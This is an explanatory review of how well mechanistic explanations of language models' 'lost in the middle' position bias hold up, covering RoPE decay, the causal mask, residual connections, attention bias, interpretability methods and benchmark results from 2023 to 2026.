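# How often mechanistic explanations of language model failures survive later scrutiny

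## What a mechanistic explanation claims and what it means for one to survive

Large language models are neural networks that produce text by predicting one small piece after another. Many of their mistakes recur, such as miscounting the letters in a word, failing to reverse a learned fact, or overlooking a sentence in the middle of a long document that they would have used if it had come at the start. Researchers look for the causes of these recurring failures inside the model. A mechanistic explanation is a claim that a specific internal part or design feature of a model causes a specific behaviour.

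The word "mechanistic" comes from "causal mechanism", as *Mechanistic?* (2024) points out, so a correlation between an internal part of a model and a failure is not enough for a mechanistic explanation. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) gives a fuller account, in which the explanation identifies the parts of a mechanism, their effects on one another, and the organisation that lets them produce the phenomenon. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adds that the explanation must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible result would count against it.

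That last condition can be hard to apply. In *Found in the Middle*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave Vicuna-7B, an open chat model from 2023, a question and ten documents, only one of which contained the answer. They scored 500 questions with that document at each of several positions. The model answered 64.0% correctly when the document came first, 57.4% when it came fifth and 64.8% when it came last. They argued that the drop in the middle was partly caused by the position encoding, the component that supplies information about where each word stands, because it weakens the link between distant words. When they changed the encoding so that distances counted as shorter, without retraining the model, accuracy with the document in fifth position rose to 63.0%.

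The improvement seems to support this explanation but does not prove it. A dip remained (65.6% first, 67.2% last), and a repair can work for reasons its inventors did not have in mind. Working out what would show the explanation wrong takes some knowledge of what a position encoding does and which other parts might be at fault.

### The parts of a transformer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, usually words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. In the small model Qwen2-0.5B, each embedding has 896 numbers. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers (24 in Qwen2-0.5B), and each layer performs two operations, attention and a feed-forward step.

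Attention is the operation by which each position takes a weighted average of information from other positions. Every position $i$ computes three vectors from its current one: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ depends on how well the query of $i$ matches the key of $j$:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{r \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_r/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad j \le i,$$

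where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. This formula is the softmax. It turns any set of scores into positive weights that sum to one, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Position $i$ then receives the sum of the values $v_j$, each multiplied by its weight. A layer runs several such operations side by side, and each of them is an attention head.

The condition $j \le i$ is the causal mask, the rule that a position may attend only to itself and earlier positions. A question at the end of a prompt can therefore attend to all ten documents, while the fifth document cannot attend to anything after it. Every position can attend to the first token.

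The layer adds the output of attention to each position's existing vector through the residual connection, which carries the vector forward unchanged and adds every layer's output to it. Next, a small feed-forward network transforms each position's vector separately, and the layer adds its output in the same way. Only attention moves information from one position to another.

The softmax formula doesn't include the distance between tokens, so apart from the mask, attention would treat a shuffled text like the original. Designers therefore add a position encoding, most commonly rotary position encoding (RoPE). RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and turns each pair, like the hand of a clock, by an angle proportional to the token's position. The score becomes $q_i^{\top} R(i-j)\, k_j/\sqrt{d}$, where $R(i-j)$ is a rotation that depends only on the distance between the two tokens.

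Some pairs turn fast and others slowly. Once a pair has made a full turn, it no longer gives a consistent signal of distance. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs*, by a different team (Zhang, Ping and colleagues, 2026), calculates the size of this effect for a typical setting with 64 pairs. About 53 of them still give a coherent signal at a distance of 100 tokens, but only about 30 do at 32,000. This is the long-range decay that supposedly hides the fifth document.

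RoPE's decay with distance would, on its own, make the first document the hardest to use, because it is farthest from the question. Vicuna-7B used that document well, so something else must favour the start of the prompt. Zhang, Chen and colleagues attributed this to the causal mask, which lets early tokens pass through more rounds of attention than late ones. Their explanation included both decay and the mask from the beginning, though it is easy to shorten it to "RoPE causes lost in the middle".

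### Three questions inside one claim

The shortened claim runs together three questions, which have separate answers.

- **Recurrence:** does the behaviour come back with other prompts and other models?
- **Contribution:** does the named part contribute to the behaviour in the models studied?
- **Scope:** does that part account for most of the failure, and does it do so in other models?

The failure clearly recurred among models of Vicuna-7B's generation. On the ten-document test, which Nelson Liu and colleagues devised in 2023, Vicuna-7B showed the dip in accuracy that they had found in other models. The dip was far deeper on a second task, in which the model had to look up one of fifty keys in a list. Accuracy was 92.0% for the first key, 8.0% for the thirtieth and 30.0% for the last.

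The evidence that the encoding contributes to the dip is good but odd. In the ten-document test, altering the encoding cut the dip from 7.0 points to 3.4, measured against the average of the two ends. The alteration divided positions by a factor between 1.2 and 1.8 that differed from head to head. Heads that found the relevant text wherever it stood got the smallest factors, and heads that mostly attended to the beginning and end got the largest. When Zhang and colleagues assigned the same factors to heads at random, accuracy at the fifth place fell to 55.0%, below the unaltered model. If decay in general caused the dip, shortening distances by the same average amount should have helped a little. The experiment therefore supports the narrower claim that the encoding matters in particular heads.

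Scope is harder still to establish, because it concerns whether a finding about one model applies to another. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, treats each trained model as one instance, determined by its architecture, initial random weights and training data, and asks in what respect a mechanism could be "the same" in two models. It might have the same function, arise at the same point in training, sit in the same layer, connect to the same neighbours or occupy a similar region of the weights. Trott followed heads that attend to the preceding token through nine training runs at each of four model sizes. The heads emerged at around 1,000 training steps in nearly every run, but their location varied a good deal. A claim about RoPE is easier to extend in one respect, since anyone can check whether another model uses RoPE, but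 finding out whether it does the same harm there takes an experiment.

The repair from 2024 has now met newer models. The 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues applied it, with its default settings, to four of them, and the average score over five long-input tasks fell every time:

| Model | Unaltered | With the 2024 repair |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.6 | 53.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 69.2 | 64.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 65.0 | 48.8 |
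| Granite-3.3-8B | 59.4 | 45.7 |

This counts against the repair but is only weak evidence against the explanation. The averages compare inputs of different lengths and do not account for where in the input the fact appeared. Shortening distances also interferes with the model's use of local word order, which the fast-turning pairs encode. The same team's method shortens distances only across text that has little to do with the question, and it raised the average on all four models by 2.4 to 8.9 points. The team still names decay as a possible partial cause.

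### What each kind of test can establish

Most of the argument about causes relies on the terms "necessary" and "sufficient". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a part as necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour disappear, and as sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that part is active. A part can also contribute without being either, as one of several causes that each strengthen the behaviour somewhat.

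**Ablation** means removing or neutralising an internal part to test whether it is necessary for a behaviour, for instance by overwriting a head's output with zeros or with its average value. It suits parts that can be removed without disrupting much else, such as a single head, but not RoPE. A model trained with RoPE also relies on it for word order, so switching it off would damage far more than the use of the fifth document.

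**Activation patching** is more selective. It copies an internal value from one run of a model into another. Suppose the question asks when a bridge opened, the fifth document gives the year as 1932, and the model answers correctly. The procedure that Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out would then go like this:

1. Write a second prompt that differs only in the year, say 1957.
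2. Run the model on the 1932 prompt and save its internal values.
3. Run it on the 1957 prompt, but overwrite one value, such as one head's output at one position, with the saved one.
4. Measure how far the answer moves from 1957 towards 1932.
5. Repeat for other heads, layers and positions.

The result is a map of the places that carry the year from the document to the answer. It covers only what differs between the two prompts, so it omits parts that detect a question about dates or keep the sentence grammatical, because they do the same thing in both runs.

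Copying from the 1932 run into the 1957 run tests whether a part is sufficient to restore the answer "1932". Copying the other way tests whether the part is necessary to maintain it. If one head locates the right document, another picks out the year, and the model needs both, then restoring either head alone doesn't bring the answer back, but breaking either one spoils it. If two heads each carry the year independently, restoring one is enough, but breaking one changes nothing. An experimenter who copies in only one direction will miss parts in one of these two cases.

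Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that such results are often overstated. A successful patch shows that changing a part shifts the output on average over the tested prompts, but not that the part is *the* mechanism, because other pathways might have the same effect. They also treat necessity more strictly than Heimersheim and Nanda do, as a claim about what would have happened on a particular prompt without the part, which an average effect does not establish. In practice, the best evidence is a combination. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls for patching that restores the behaviour, ablation that destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit (a subset of a model's parts said to carry out one behaviour) that preserves it, and an effect that carries over to examples held back from the analysis. Patching and ablation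 can still mislead, for example when a backup head takes over from an ablated one.

**Retraining with one factor changed** avoids the problem of switching off a part the model has come to rely on. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, trained small attention-only networks to find a matching item among eight, using rotary position encoding, the older sinusoidal encoding or none. When the answers in the training data came first or last equally often, both encodings produced a U-shaped accuracy curve, while the network with a causal mask and no encoding favoured only the first position. When the answers were spread evenly, no U-shape appeared with any encoding. In this toy setting, some position encoding was necessary but not sufficient for the U-shape.

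The same design works for other suspected causes. In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, Yu, Han and Park (2026) varied only where the relevant passage appeared in the training documents, and repeated this for eight models that rank documents for search. One of the eight acquired a position bias even though it had no position encoding. It may still have had information about position, because a model can recover positions from the causal mask alone, as *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) explains. Retraining gives convincing evidence about the models that are retrained, which are mostly small because retraining is expensive.

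A mathematical proof can cover every model that meets its assumptions, so its relevance to a particular model depends on how well that model fits them. Wu and colleagues proved that in a deep network of masked attention without residual connections, influence converges on the first token, which favors the start of the input but not the end. In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) restored the residual connection, left out the feed-forward step, assumed random untrained weights, and derived a U-shape without RoPE. Measurements on an untrained Qwen2-0.5B agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.99 between the curves with and without RoPE. So RoPE is not necessary for a U-shape in that setting. But the curve describes how strongly each input position influences the final one, which Chowdhury does not equate with the accuracy of answers.

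Huan and Yuan (2026), in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, kept the feed-forward layers and let the weights change during training. In this more general setting, neither the mask nor the residual connection forces a U-shape by itself. The two results are compatible because Chowdhury's derivation describes the model before training.

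### Four verdicts

A claim is **confirmed** if it held under independent test. It is **refined** if it held with a narrower scope or a changed cause, **contested** if there is good evidence on both sides, and **refuted** if it failed a direct test. The verdict attaches to a particular version of the claim. The evidence above gives four versions of the RoPE explanation four different results:

| Version of the claim | Verdict | Reason |
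|---|---|---|
| Models of Vicuna-7B's generation use facts in the middle worst | Confirmed | A second team found the dip again |
| RoPE's decay contributes to the dip in Vicuna-7B | Refined | Shortening distances halves the dip, but only with factors matched to particular heads |
| RoPE's decay accounts for most of the failure, across models | Contested | One repair fails on newer models and another works; a U-shaped influence exists without RoPE |
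| Without a position encoding there is no position bias | Refuted | Networks trained without one still developed a bias |

Verdicts also change over time. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the mechanism behind one behaviour of a neural network, using methods too different for their results to be compared directly. A third study later found each of them partly right. The explanations would have counted as contested after the second study and as refined after the third.

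## Lost in the middle: whether the failure itself has lasted

In 2023, language models were clearly less accurate when the answer was in the middle of the input. Since then, the size and even the shape of this dip have depended on the model, the length of the input, the task and the text surrounding the answer.

### The U-shaped curve of 2023

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google and that a Wikipedia paragraph answers. They put each paragraph among 9, 19 or 29 distractors, which were the passages that a search system ranked as most relevant among those without the answer. A response counted as correct if it contained any of the accepted answers. With the paragraph at each of five places among twenty documents, the percentages of correct responses were:

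| Model | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Best minus worst | No documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 22.0 | 56.1 |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 16.1 | 35.0 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 4.5 | 31.5 |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 4.2 | 48.3 |

OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse with the answer in the tenth document than with no documents. But even then, the effect of position varied widely between models. Claude-1.3 lost only about four points when the answer was in the middle, and LongChat-13B barely recovered when it was at the end. GPT-4, which the team tested on 500 of the questions, scored higher than the others but still had a U-shaped curve.

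A second task, key lookup, used lists of 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random identifiers to remove almost everything linguistic. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect at every length. The longer-input version of GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6% accuracy at its worst position in the list of 300. When Liu and colleagues wrote the key before the list as well as after it, the same model got every item right. Repeating the question before and after the documents hardly changed the curve for the document task.

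### One model, several curves

Results for one small model, Llama-2 7B, varied with the set-up. With twenty documents, Liu and colleagues found only a recency bias in it, while the 13B and 70B versions showed the full U-shaped curve. In March 2026 an independent replication ran a quantized copy, which stores the model's weights at lower precision to save memory, on the original ten-document data. It tested all 2,655 questions with the relevant document placed first, fifth and last. Accuracy was again lowest in the middle, though the curve was lopsided.

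In *Lost but Not Only in the Middle*, Hutter, Rau and colleagues found yet another pattern in the chat version. With five documents and questions from the same Google collection, its score was about 12% lower when the answer came last than when it came first, a primacy effect. On a second question set, it scored higher when the answer was in any of the three middle positions than when it was at either end.

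The choice of distractors accounts for part of this. When Hutter and colleagues replaced related passages with random ones, Llama-2's loss shrank from 12.45% to 1.16%. Mixtral-8x7B did better with the answer at the end, and that advantage shrank from 6.81% to 1.95%. None of the three larger models they tested showed a significant position bias among random documents. Liu and colleagues had still found a dip with random distractors, so easy distractors can hide the effect but don't always do so.

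*Lost in the Evidence?* (2026), a reproduction study of document order and input size, drew repeated subsets of questions and found that small subsets can mask or exaggerate the effect of order. This caution applies to much of the later evidence, because tests of newer models often use 100 questions or fewer per condition.

### Longer inputs

The 2023 test used documents totaling a few thousand tokens. *HELMET* (2024) extended the test to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally did best with text near the end of the input. At long lengths, they often used the middle better than the start, so their performance by position no longer formed a U-shaped curve.

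Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, offered a way to reconcile the two results. They measured length as a share of each model's context window, the largest input it accepts. Six open models had windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. The team placed a short passage at the start, middle or end of irrelevant text that filled between 6% and 100% of the window. If $a_F$, $a_M$ and $a_L$ are the accuracies at the first, middle and last positions, their measure of the dip is

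$$(a_F - a_M) + (a_L - a_M)$$

when both differences are positive, and zero otherwise. Accuracies of 90%, 70% and 85% would give 35 points.

The dip in accuracy for information in the middle was strongest when the input filled roughly a quarter to two fifths of the context window, and it shrank sharply beyond one half. It shrank because accuracy at the start fell to the level of the middle or below it, while accuracy at the end held up. The models did not get better at using the middle. A user with a nearly full window would still lose information, including information at the start of the input.

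This pattern doesn't fit Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. McKinnon (2025), in *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*, inserted twenty invented exchanges at even intervals into the scripts of the sitcom *Friends* and asked 26 questions about them. The model answered all 26 correctly at each of seven lengths, from 13% to 92% of its million-token limit. A rule based on share of the window would predict a dip at the shorter lengths. But the test was easy, because no question paraphrased the text and no other passage contained a competing answer, so a mild bias could have gone unnoticed. *TimeStampEval* (2025) tested the same model on a harder search of long transcripts. Between 400,000 and 900,000 tokens, accuracy fell from above 95% to 84% on exact matches and from about 85% to 69% on looser ones. Those figures average over positions, so they show that length affects accuracy but not whether position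 does.

Results on tests with images also differ by model. In *MMLongCite* (2025), Gemini-3-Pro was nearly perfect wherever the evidence appeared, but the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B's performance collapsed when it had to identify the source and the evidence was 40% to 80% of the way through the input. *Document Haystack* (2025) found a mild dip in Amazon's Nova Lite and none in Gemini Flash-2.0.

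### Eight recent models compared

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, October 2026) is the broadest comparison of recent models. It tested eight. The smallest was Qwen3-1.7B, with 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the largest included GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4, which has 1.6 trillion. The researchers rebuilt the twenty-document test in English, Chinese, Arabic and Spanish, with 500 questions per language and the answer at each of the five original positions.

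They also set multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects, in those four languages and Japanese. They made option A the correct answer every time, then option B, and so on. The table gives the gap in points between the best and worst positions, with thinking modes off. "Step by step" means that the prompt asked the model to reason before answering (chain of thought).

| Model | Documents, English | Documents, four languages | Multiple choice, direct answer | Multiple choice, step by step |
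|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.0 | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.1 | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.3 | 3.9 | 8.6 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 3.3 | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.2 | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1 | 3.9 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Li and colleagues conclude that scale reduces position bias, but the evidence from documents is weaker than it looks. On English documents, the gap shrinks from 6.8 points for the smallest model to 2.1 for GPT-5.2. Averaged over four languages, however, DeepSeek-V4 has the same gap as Qwen3-8B, a model about 200 times smaller. In Arabic, DeepSeek-V4's gap is 6.2 points and Qwen3-8B's is 2.3. Most of the improvement is between the smallest model and all the others.

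Gaps of two points are also hard to tell from chance. With 500 questions, a score of 75% has a standard error of about two points, and because the gap is the best score minus the worst, random variation alone can produce one. Using the same questions at every position removes some of this noise, but not all. The pattern across positions is better evidence that some of the effect remains, since most of the models still did better with the answer at the beginning or end than in the middle.

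It is harder to say how much the failure has faded since 2023. Li and colleagues drew their distractors at random, and under that condition the larger models Hutter tested showed no significant bias. The fall from GPT-3.5-Turbo's 22 points to GPT-5.2's 2.1 therefore reflects both a better model and an easier test. Claude-1.3's gap of 4.2 points, measured in 2023 with related passages as distractors, is comparable to the gaps in the 2026 table.

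The largest gaps in the study come from multiple-choice questions and have little to do with long documents. When the prompt included five sample questions with bare answers, Qwen3-1.7B scored 56.9 points lower with the correct option at B than at A. GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points on Chinese multiple-choice questions, even with step-by-step reasoning. In these tasks, models generally did best when the correct option came first, with no matching advantage when it came last. This is a bias among short, labelled options, so it should not count as evidence for lost in the middle.

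Step-by-step reasoning narrowed the English multiple-choice gap for six of the eight models, but left GPT-5.2's unchanged and widened DeepSeek-V3.2's. Thinking modes, in which a model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, helped more and made DeepSeek-V3.2's results more even on both kinds of task. Li and colleagues looked at 65 document questions on which thinking had helped. In 38.4% of them the ordinary mode had failed to reconcile conflicting documents, and in 27.7% it had missed the most relevant one. They found no clear reason for the rest. They describe thinking models as almost immune to position bias.

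### Harder tasks than looking up a fact

That description is too strong for harder tasks. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on grade-school maths problems placed either in the middle or at the end of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens of filler, with 50 problems per condition. When the filler was other maths problems with worked solutions, Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash scored 96% with the problem at the end of 64,000 tokens and 8% with it in the middle.

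Three of the four newer models in the study showed almost no loss under the same conditions. They did much worse when the filler consisted of problems without solutions, even in an input one eighth as long:

| Model | Solved problems, 64,000 tokens: end | Middle | Unsolved problems, 8,000 tokens: end | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 96% | 100% | 68% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 94% | 96% | 98% | 78% |
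| GLM-5.1 | 96% | 98% | 100% | 64% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100% | 68% | 100% | 44% |

All of these models except GLM-5.1 ran with thinking switched on. With only fifty problems, the percentages are imprecise, but a fall from 100% to 68% is far too large to be due to chance.

This may be a different failure from the one found in 2023, though. Among the five older models, 76% of the wrong answers matched the answer to a neighbouring problem when the target problem was in the middle, compared with 22% when it was at the end. The models apparently often solved the wrong problem rather than overlooking the right one. When Zhang and colleagues added a second copy of the problem at the end of an 8,000-token input, every model came within four points of its usual score there. Two copies in the middle helped less, raising DeepSeek-V4-Pro only from 68% to 72%. Position clearly matters, but the team never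 placed the problem at the start, so nobody can tell whether the pattern is a U-shape or only an advantage for the end.

Other tests that go beyond simple lookup gave different results. For questions that require two to four passages, *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) found that answers were best when those passages came at the end and worst when they were in the middle. In open-ended question answering, *Lost-In-The-Later* found that models tended to overlook information that came later in the context, the opposite of a recency bias.

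To find the source of the reasoning failure, Veseli and colleagues paired each inference question with a lookup question about a fact the inference needed. Qwen2.5-32B answered 82% of the inference questions correctly when it had got the lookup right, and 38% when it had not. Across the six models, the dip in the middle was pronounced after failed lookups and mostly small after successful ones. Most of the bias in reasoning in their tasks therefore comes from failing to find the fact.

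### Search results and summaries

A bias that shows up in a controlled test may make little difference in use. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search system finds passages and adds them to the prompt. With one relevant passage among four harmless ones, Qwen2.5-7B's scores formed a shallow U: 80.8% when the relevant passage came first, 79.0% when it came second and 82.7% when it came last.

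Cuconasu and colleagues then used the top five results of a real search. Arranging the passages to suit the model's favoured positions gave 71.7% and shuffling them gave 71.0%, which was not a significant difference. They suggest this is because search engines also rank misleading passages highly. More than 60% of questions had at least one highly distracting passage among the top ten results. These passages do the most harm at the beginning and end, which is also where relevant passages help most. The model still has the bias, but the harm and the benefit roughly cancel.

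For summaries, part of the reported U-shape came from the measuring method. Earlier studies traced a summary to its source by counting shared word sequences, which works badly when a model rephrases. *Not Lost After All* (Rahimi, Sajjad and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with human annotations of news summaries. On one dataset, 50% of the source sentences picked by word matching were correct, compared with 78% of those picked by a model that compares meanings. Word matching also gave too little weight to the beginnings of articles and too much to the ends.

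With the better method, five models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo, drew most heavily on the beginning, though less so than human writers, and did not neglect the middle. When Rahimi and colleagues joined two documents and swapped their order, models still took significantly more sentences from a document when it came second in 11 of 15 combinations of model and dataset, but the difference was always less than one sentence. However, *PoSum-Bench* (Sun, Delphin-Poulat and colleagues, 2025), which also compared meanings, found that summaries of English and French conversations often overemphasise the beginning or end and neglect the middle, so the correction for news articles evidently doesn't apply to every kind of text.

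### Consequences for explanations that call the bias built in

Later work confirmed the U-shape in the models of 2023 but refined the claim that language models in general show it. This is a problem for explanations that attribute the U-shape to parts of the architecture, such as the causal mask or the position encoding. If the architecture alone determined how accuracy varies with position, the curve should stay the same as long as the architecture does.

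Three results refute the strongest version of the architectural explanation, which is that a model's architecture makes the lost-in-the-middle failure unavoidable. DeepSeek-V3.2 has the same weights, mask and position encoding whether its thinking mode is on or off, yet its accuracy varies less across positions when thinking is on. GPT-3.5-Turbo went from 45.6% at its worst position to a perfect score when the key appeared twice. The models that Veseli and colleagues tested lost their U-shaped accuracy curve as the input grew.

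A weaker version of the explanation survives, in which the architecture creates a tendency that training, prompting or extra reasoning can offset. A flat accuracy curve is poor evidence against it. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered every question correctly in the *Friends* test, so its results can't show whether some positions were harder than others. DeepSeek-V4's accuracy was nearly flat on English documents but fell 32 points in the middle of a list of unsolved problems. If the underlying imbalance remains, a hard enough task may expose it.

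This is difficult to check in closed models. McKinnon suggests that Gemini's results may be partly due to a better position encoding, and names ALiBi, which lowers attention scores in proportion to the distance between tokens. But MPT-30B-Instruct used ALiBi in 2023 and still had a U-shaped curve, so ALiBi alone is unlikely to explain Gemini's results.

The weaker version is also harder to test, because an explanation that allows the dip to appear, vanish and return can fit almost any accuracy curve. To be testable, it has to predict which tasks or lengths will bring the dip back, or identify an imbalance inside the model that researchers can measure even when all the answers are correct.

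## Position bias blamed on the architecture

Researchers have found two imbalances of this kind inside language models. One is in the attention weights, which tend to be higher for documents at the start and end of a prompt. The other is in influence, or how much the output would change if the input at one position changed slightly. Both can be U-shaped, and researchers have used both to explain why models fail to use facts in the middle of a prompt. But they are separate quantities, since a network can have U-shaped influence even when its attention weights are uniform.

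The suspected cause of position bias has changed several times. RoPE's decay with distance can account only for an advantage at the end of the prompt, and the causal mask only for one at the start. In 2026, Chowdhury and a team at the University of Hamburg each added the residual connection to the explanation to account for the advantage at the end.

### Attention weights

Three months after Zhang and colleagues' *Found in the Middle*, Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024) published a different paper with the same main title. They gave Vicuna-7B twenty documents, with the answer in the tenth, and examined the questions it got wrong. Averaged over all layers and heads, attention was higher for documents near the beginning and end than for those in the middle. The pattern remained when they shuffled the documents, so it did not depend on their content. In 526 of 712 wrong answers, the document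 that the answer most resembled was in the half of the documents that received more attention.

Because this is only a correlation, Hsieh and colleagues also changed the weights. They assumed that the attention a document receives is a simple sum:

$$\text{attention}(d, k) = \text{relevance}(d) + \text{bias}(k) + \text{noise},$$

where $d$ is the document and $k$ its position. To estimate the bias, they put the same dummy document at every position in turn. Its relevance never changes, so any difference in its attention comes from position. Suppose the first document gets 7 units of attention and the tenth gets 5, while the dummy gets 6 units in first place and 2 in tenth. Subtracting leaves 1 for the first document and 3 for the tenth, so the tenth is the more relevant.

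The sum is only approximate. If it were exact, a position that gets more attention than another with one document would do so with every document, and Hsieh and colleagues found that this held in 83% of the cases they checked. Still, when the answer was in the middle of twenty documents, the right document ranked among the top three by attention for 20.5% of questions before the correction and 68.3% after it. The model's attention evidently reflected which document was relevant, but the effect of position hid this. When they redistributed attention according to the corrected values, accuracy with the answer in the middle rose by 6 to 15 points in Vicuna-7B and Tulu-2-7B.

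This is good evidence that uneven attention contributes to the failure in these two models. How much it contributes is less certain, because the repair both removes the bias and concentrates attention, to an adjustable degree, on whichever documents look relevant. Removing the bias alone should have hurt accuracy when the answer was in the first document, since that document would lose its advantage. Instead, the repair gave better results in 22 of 24 conditions, including most of those with the answer at the start or end.

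Hsieh and colleagues named the training text, the architecture and the optimisation process as possible sources of the attention bias, but did not claim to know the cause. A later experiment counts against the architecture as the only source. In *Attention Basin*, Yi, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured U-shaped attention over documents in ten models, then removed punctuation, capital letters and the document numbers. The U-shape disappeared. The mask, the residual connections and the position encoding were the same in both conditions, so the pattern must also depend on how a trained model handles the structure of its input.

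### The causal mask and the start of the prompt

Wu and colleagues prove that, without residual connections, influence converges on the first token because early tokens have more routes to the last position. With two layers, token 1 can reach position 4 by four routes: through position 2, through position 3, directly in the first layer, or directly in the second. Token 4 has only one route, which is to stay in place in both layers. Each added layer gives early tokens more routes.

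Decay with distance works against this by weakening long steps. Wu and colleagues combined the two effects for ALiBi, with a penalty of $m$ per token of distance. Up to constant factors, a token at distance $x$ then has influence

$$\binom{t+x}{x}\, e^{-mx}$$

after $t+1$ layers. The binomial coefficient counts the routes, and the exponential is the penalty for distance. The product peaks at a distance of about $t/(e^m-1)$. With $m = 0.05$, that is about 450 tokens back in a network of 24 layers and about 920 in one of 48. More layers favour early text, and stronger decay favours recent text. RoPE has a similar effect if a model relies on its slowest-turning pairs, but its decay is much weaker.

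The formula has a single peak, which can fall at the start, the end or a point in between, so it cannot make the middle worst. This undercuts a natural explanation of "lost in the middle", in which the mask raises the start, decay raises the end and neither raises the middle. That explanation would work if the two effects were added, but the formula multiplies them.

Wu and colleagues' small trained networks fit this account. When answers were spread evenly over the training examples, deeper networks favoured earlier positions more strongly, whichever positional encoding they used. ALiBi-style decay offset this preference more than RoPE did.

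MIT News' *Unpacking the bias of large language models* (2025) presented this work as discovering the "root cause" of position bias, though it added that training data also contribute. The "root cause" claim was too strong, because the theorem predicts a preference for the start alone, and real models with dozens of layers do not ignore everything after the first token.

### Residual connections and the end of the prompt

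Chowdhury worked out the effect of residual connections in an untrained network, where the calculation is simple. Random queries and keys have nothing to do with each other, so their scores are all close to zero, and the softmax gives every available position the same weight. Position $i$ then takes an equal share, $1/i$, from itself and from each earlier position. For four tokens, the shares form the matrix

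$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\ \tfrac12&\tfrac12&0&0\\ \tfrac13&\tfrac13&\tfrac13&0\\ \tfrac14&\tfrac14&\tfrac14&\tfrac14\end{pmatrix},$$

in which row $i$ holds the shares for position $i$. RoPE makes no difference at this stage, because rotating a random vector just gives another random vector.

Running two layers means multiplying $M$ by itself, and the last row of $M^2$ gives each token's influence on the last position. Token 1 contributes to all four positions in the first layer, and the last position then takes a quarter from each. Its influence is therefore

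$$\tfrac14\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac14\right) \approx 0.521.$$

Token 4 contributes only to itself, which gives $\tfrac14 \times \tfrac14 \approx 0.063$. The bias towards the start that Wu and colleagues proved for deep networks already appears with two layers.

With a residual connection, each position keeps a share $1-a$ of its own vector and takes only the share $a$ from attention. The matrix for one layer becomes

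$$N = (1-a)I + aM,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every position unchanged. Two layers give

$$N^2 = (1-a)^2 I + 2a(1-a)M + a^2M^2.$$

With $a=0.5$, token 4 gets 0.25 from the residual path, 0.125 from the routes that use attention once and 0.016 from the route that uses it twice, for a total of 0.391. Token 1 has no purely residual path to the last position, so it gets only 0.125 from the routes that use attention once and 0.130 from those that use it twice, for a total of 0.255. Tokens 2 and 3 each get less than token 1 or token 4, so the totals form a U shape.

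The shape depends on both $a$ and the number of layers, as the same calculation for 24 layers shows:

| Layers | Share from attention ($a$) | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 (no residual connection) | 0.521 | 0.271 | 0.146 | 0.063 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.255 | 0.193 | 0.161 | 0.391 |
| 24 | 0.5 | 0.997 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 24 | 0.05 | 0.296 | 0.173 | 0.131 | 0.400 |

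With 24 layers and $a=0.5$, the first token dominates almost completely despite the residual connections. The U returns if each layer takes only 5% from attention ($a=0.05$). The shape depends roughly on the total amount of mixing, $a$ times the number of layers. This product is 1 in the two-layer U, 1.2 in the 24-layer U and 12 in the network where the first token dominates.

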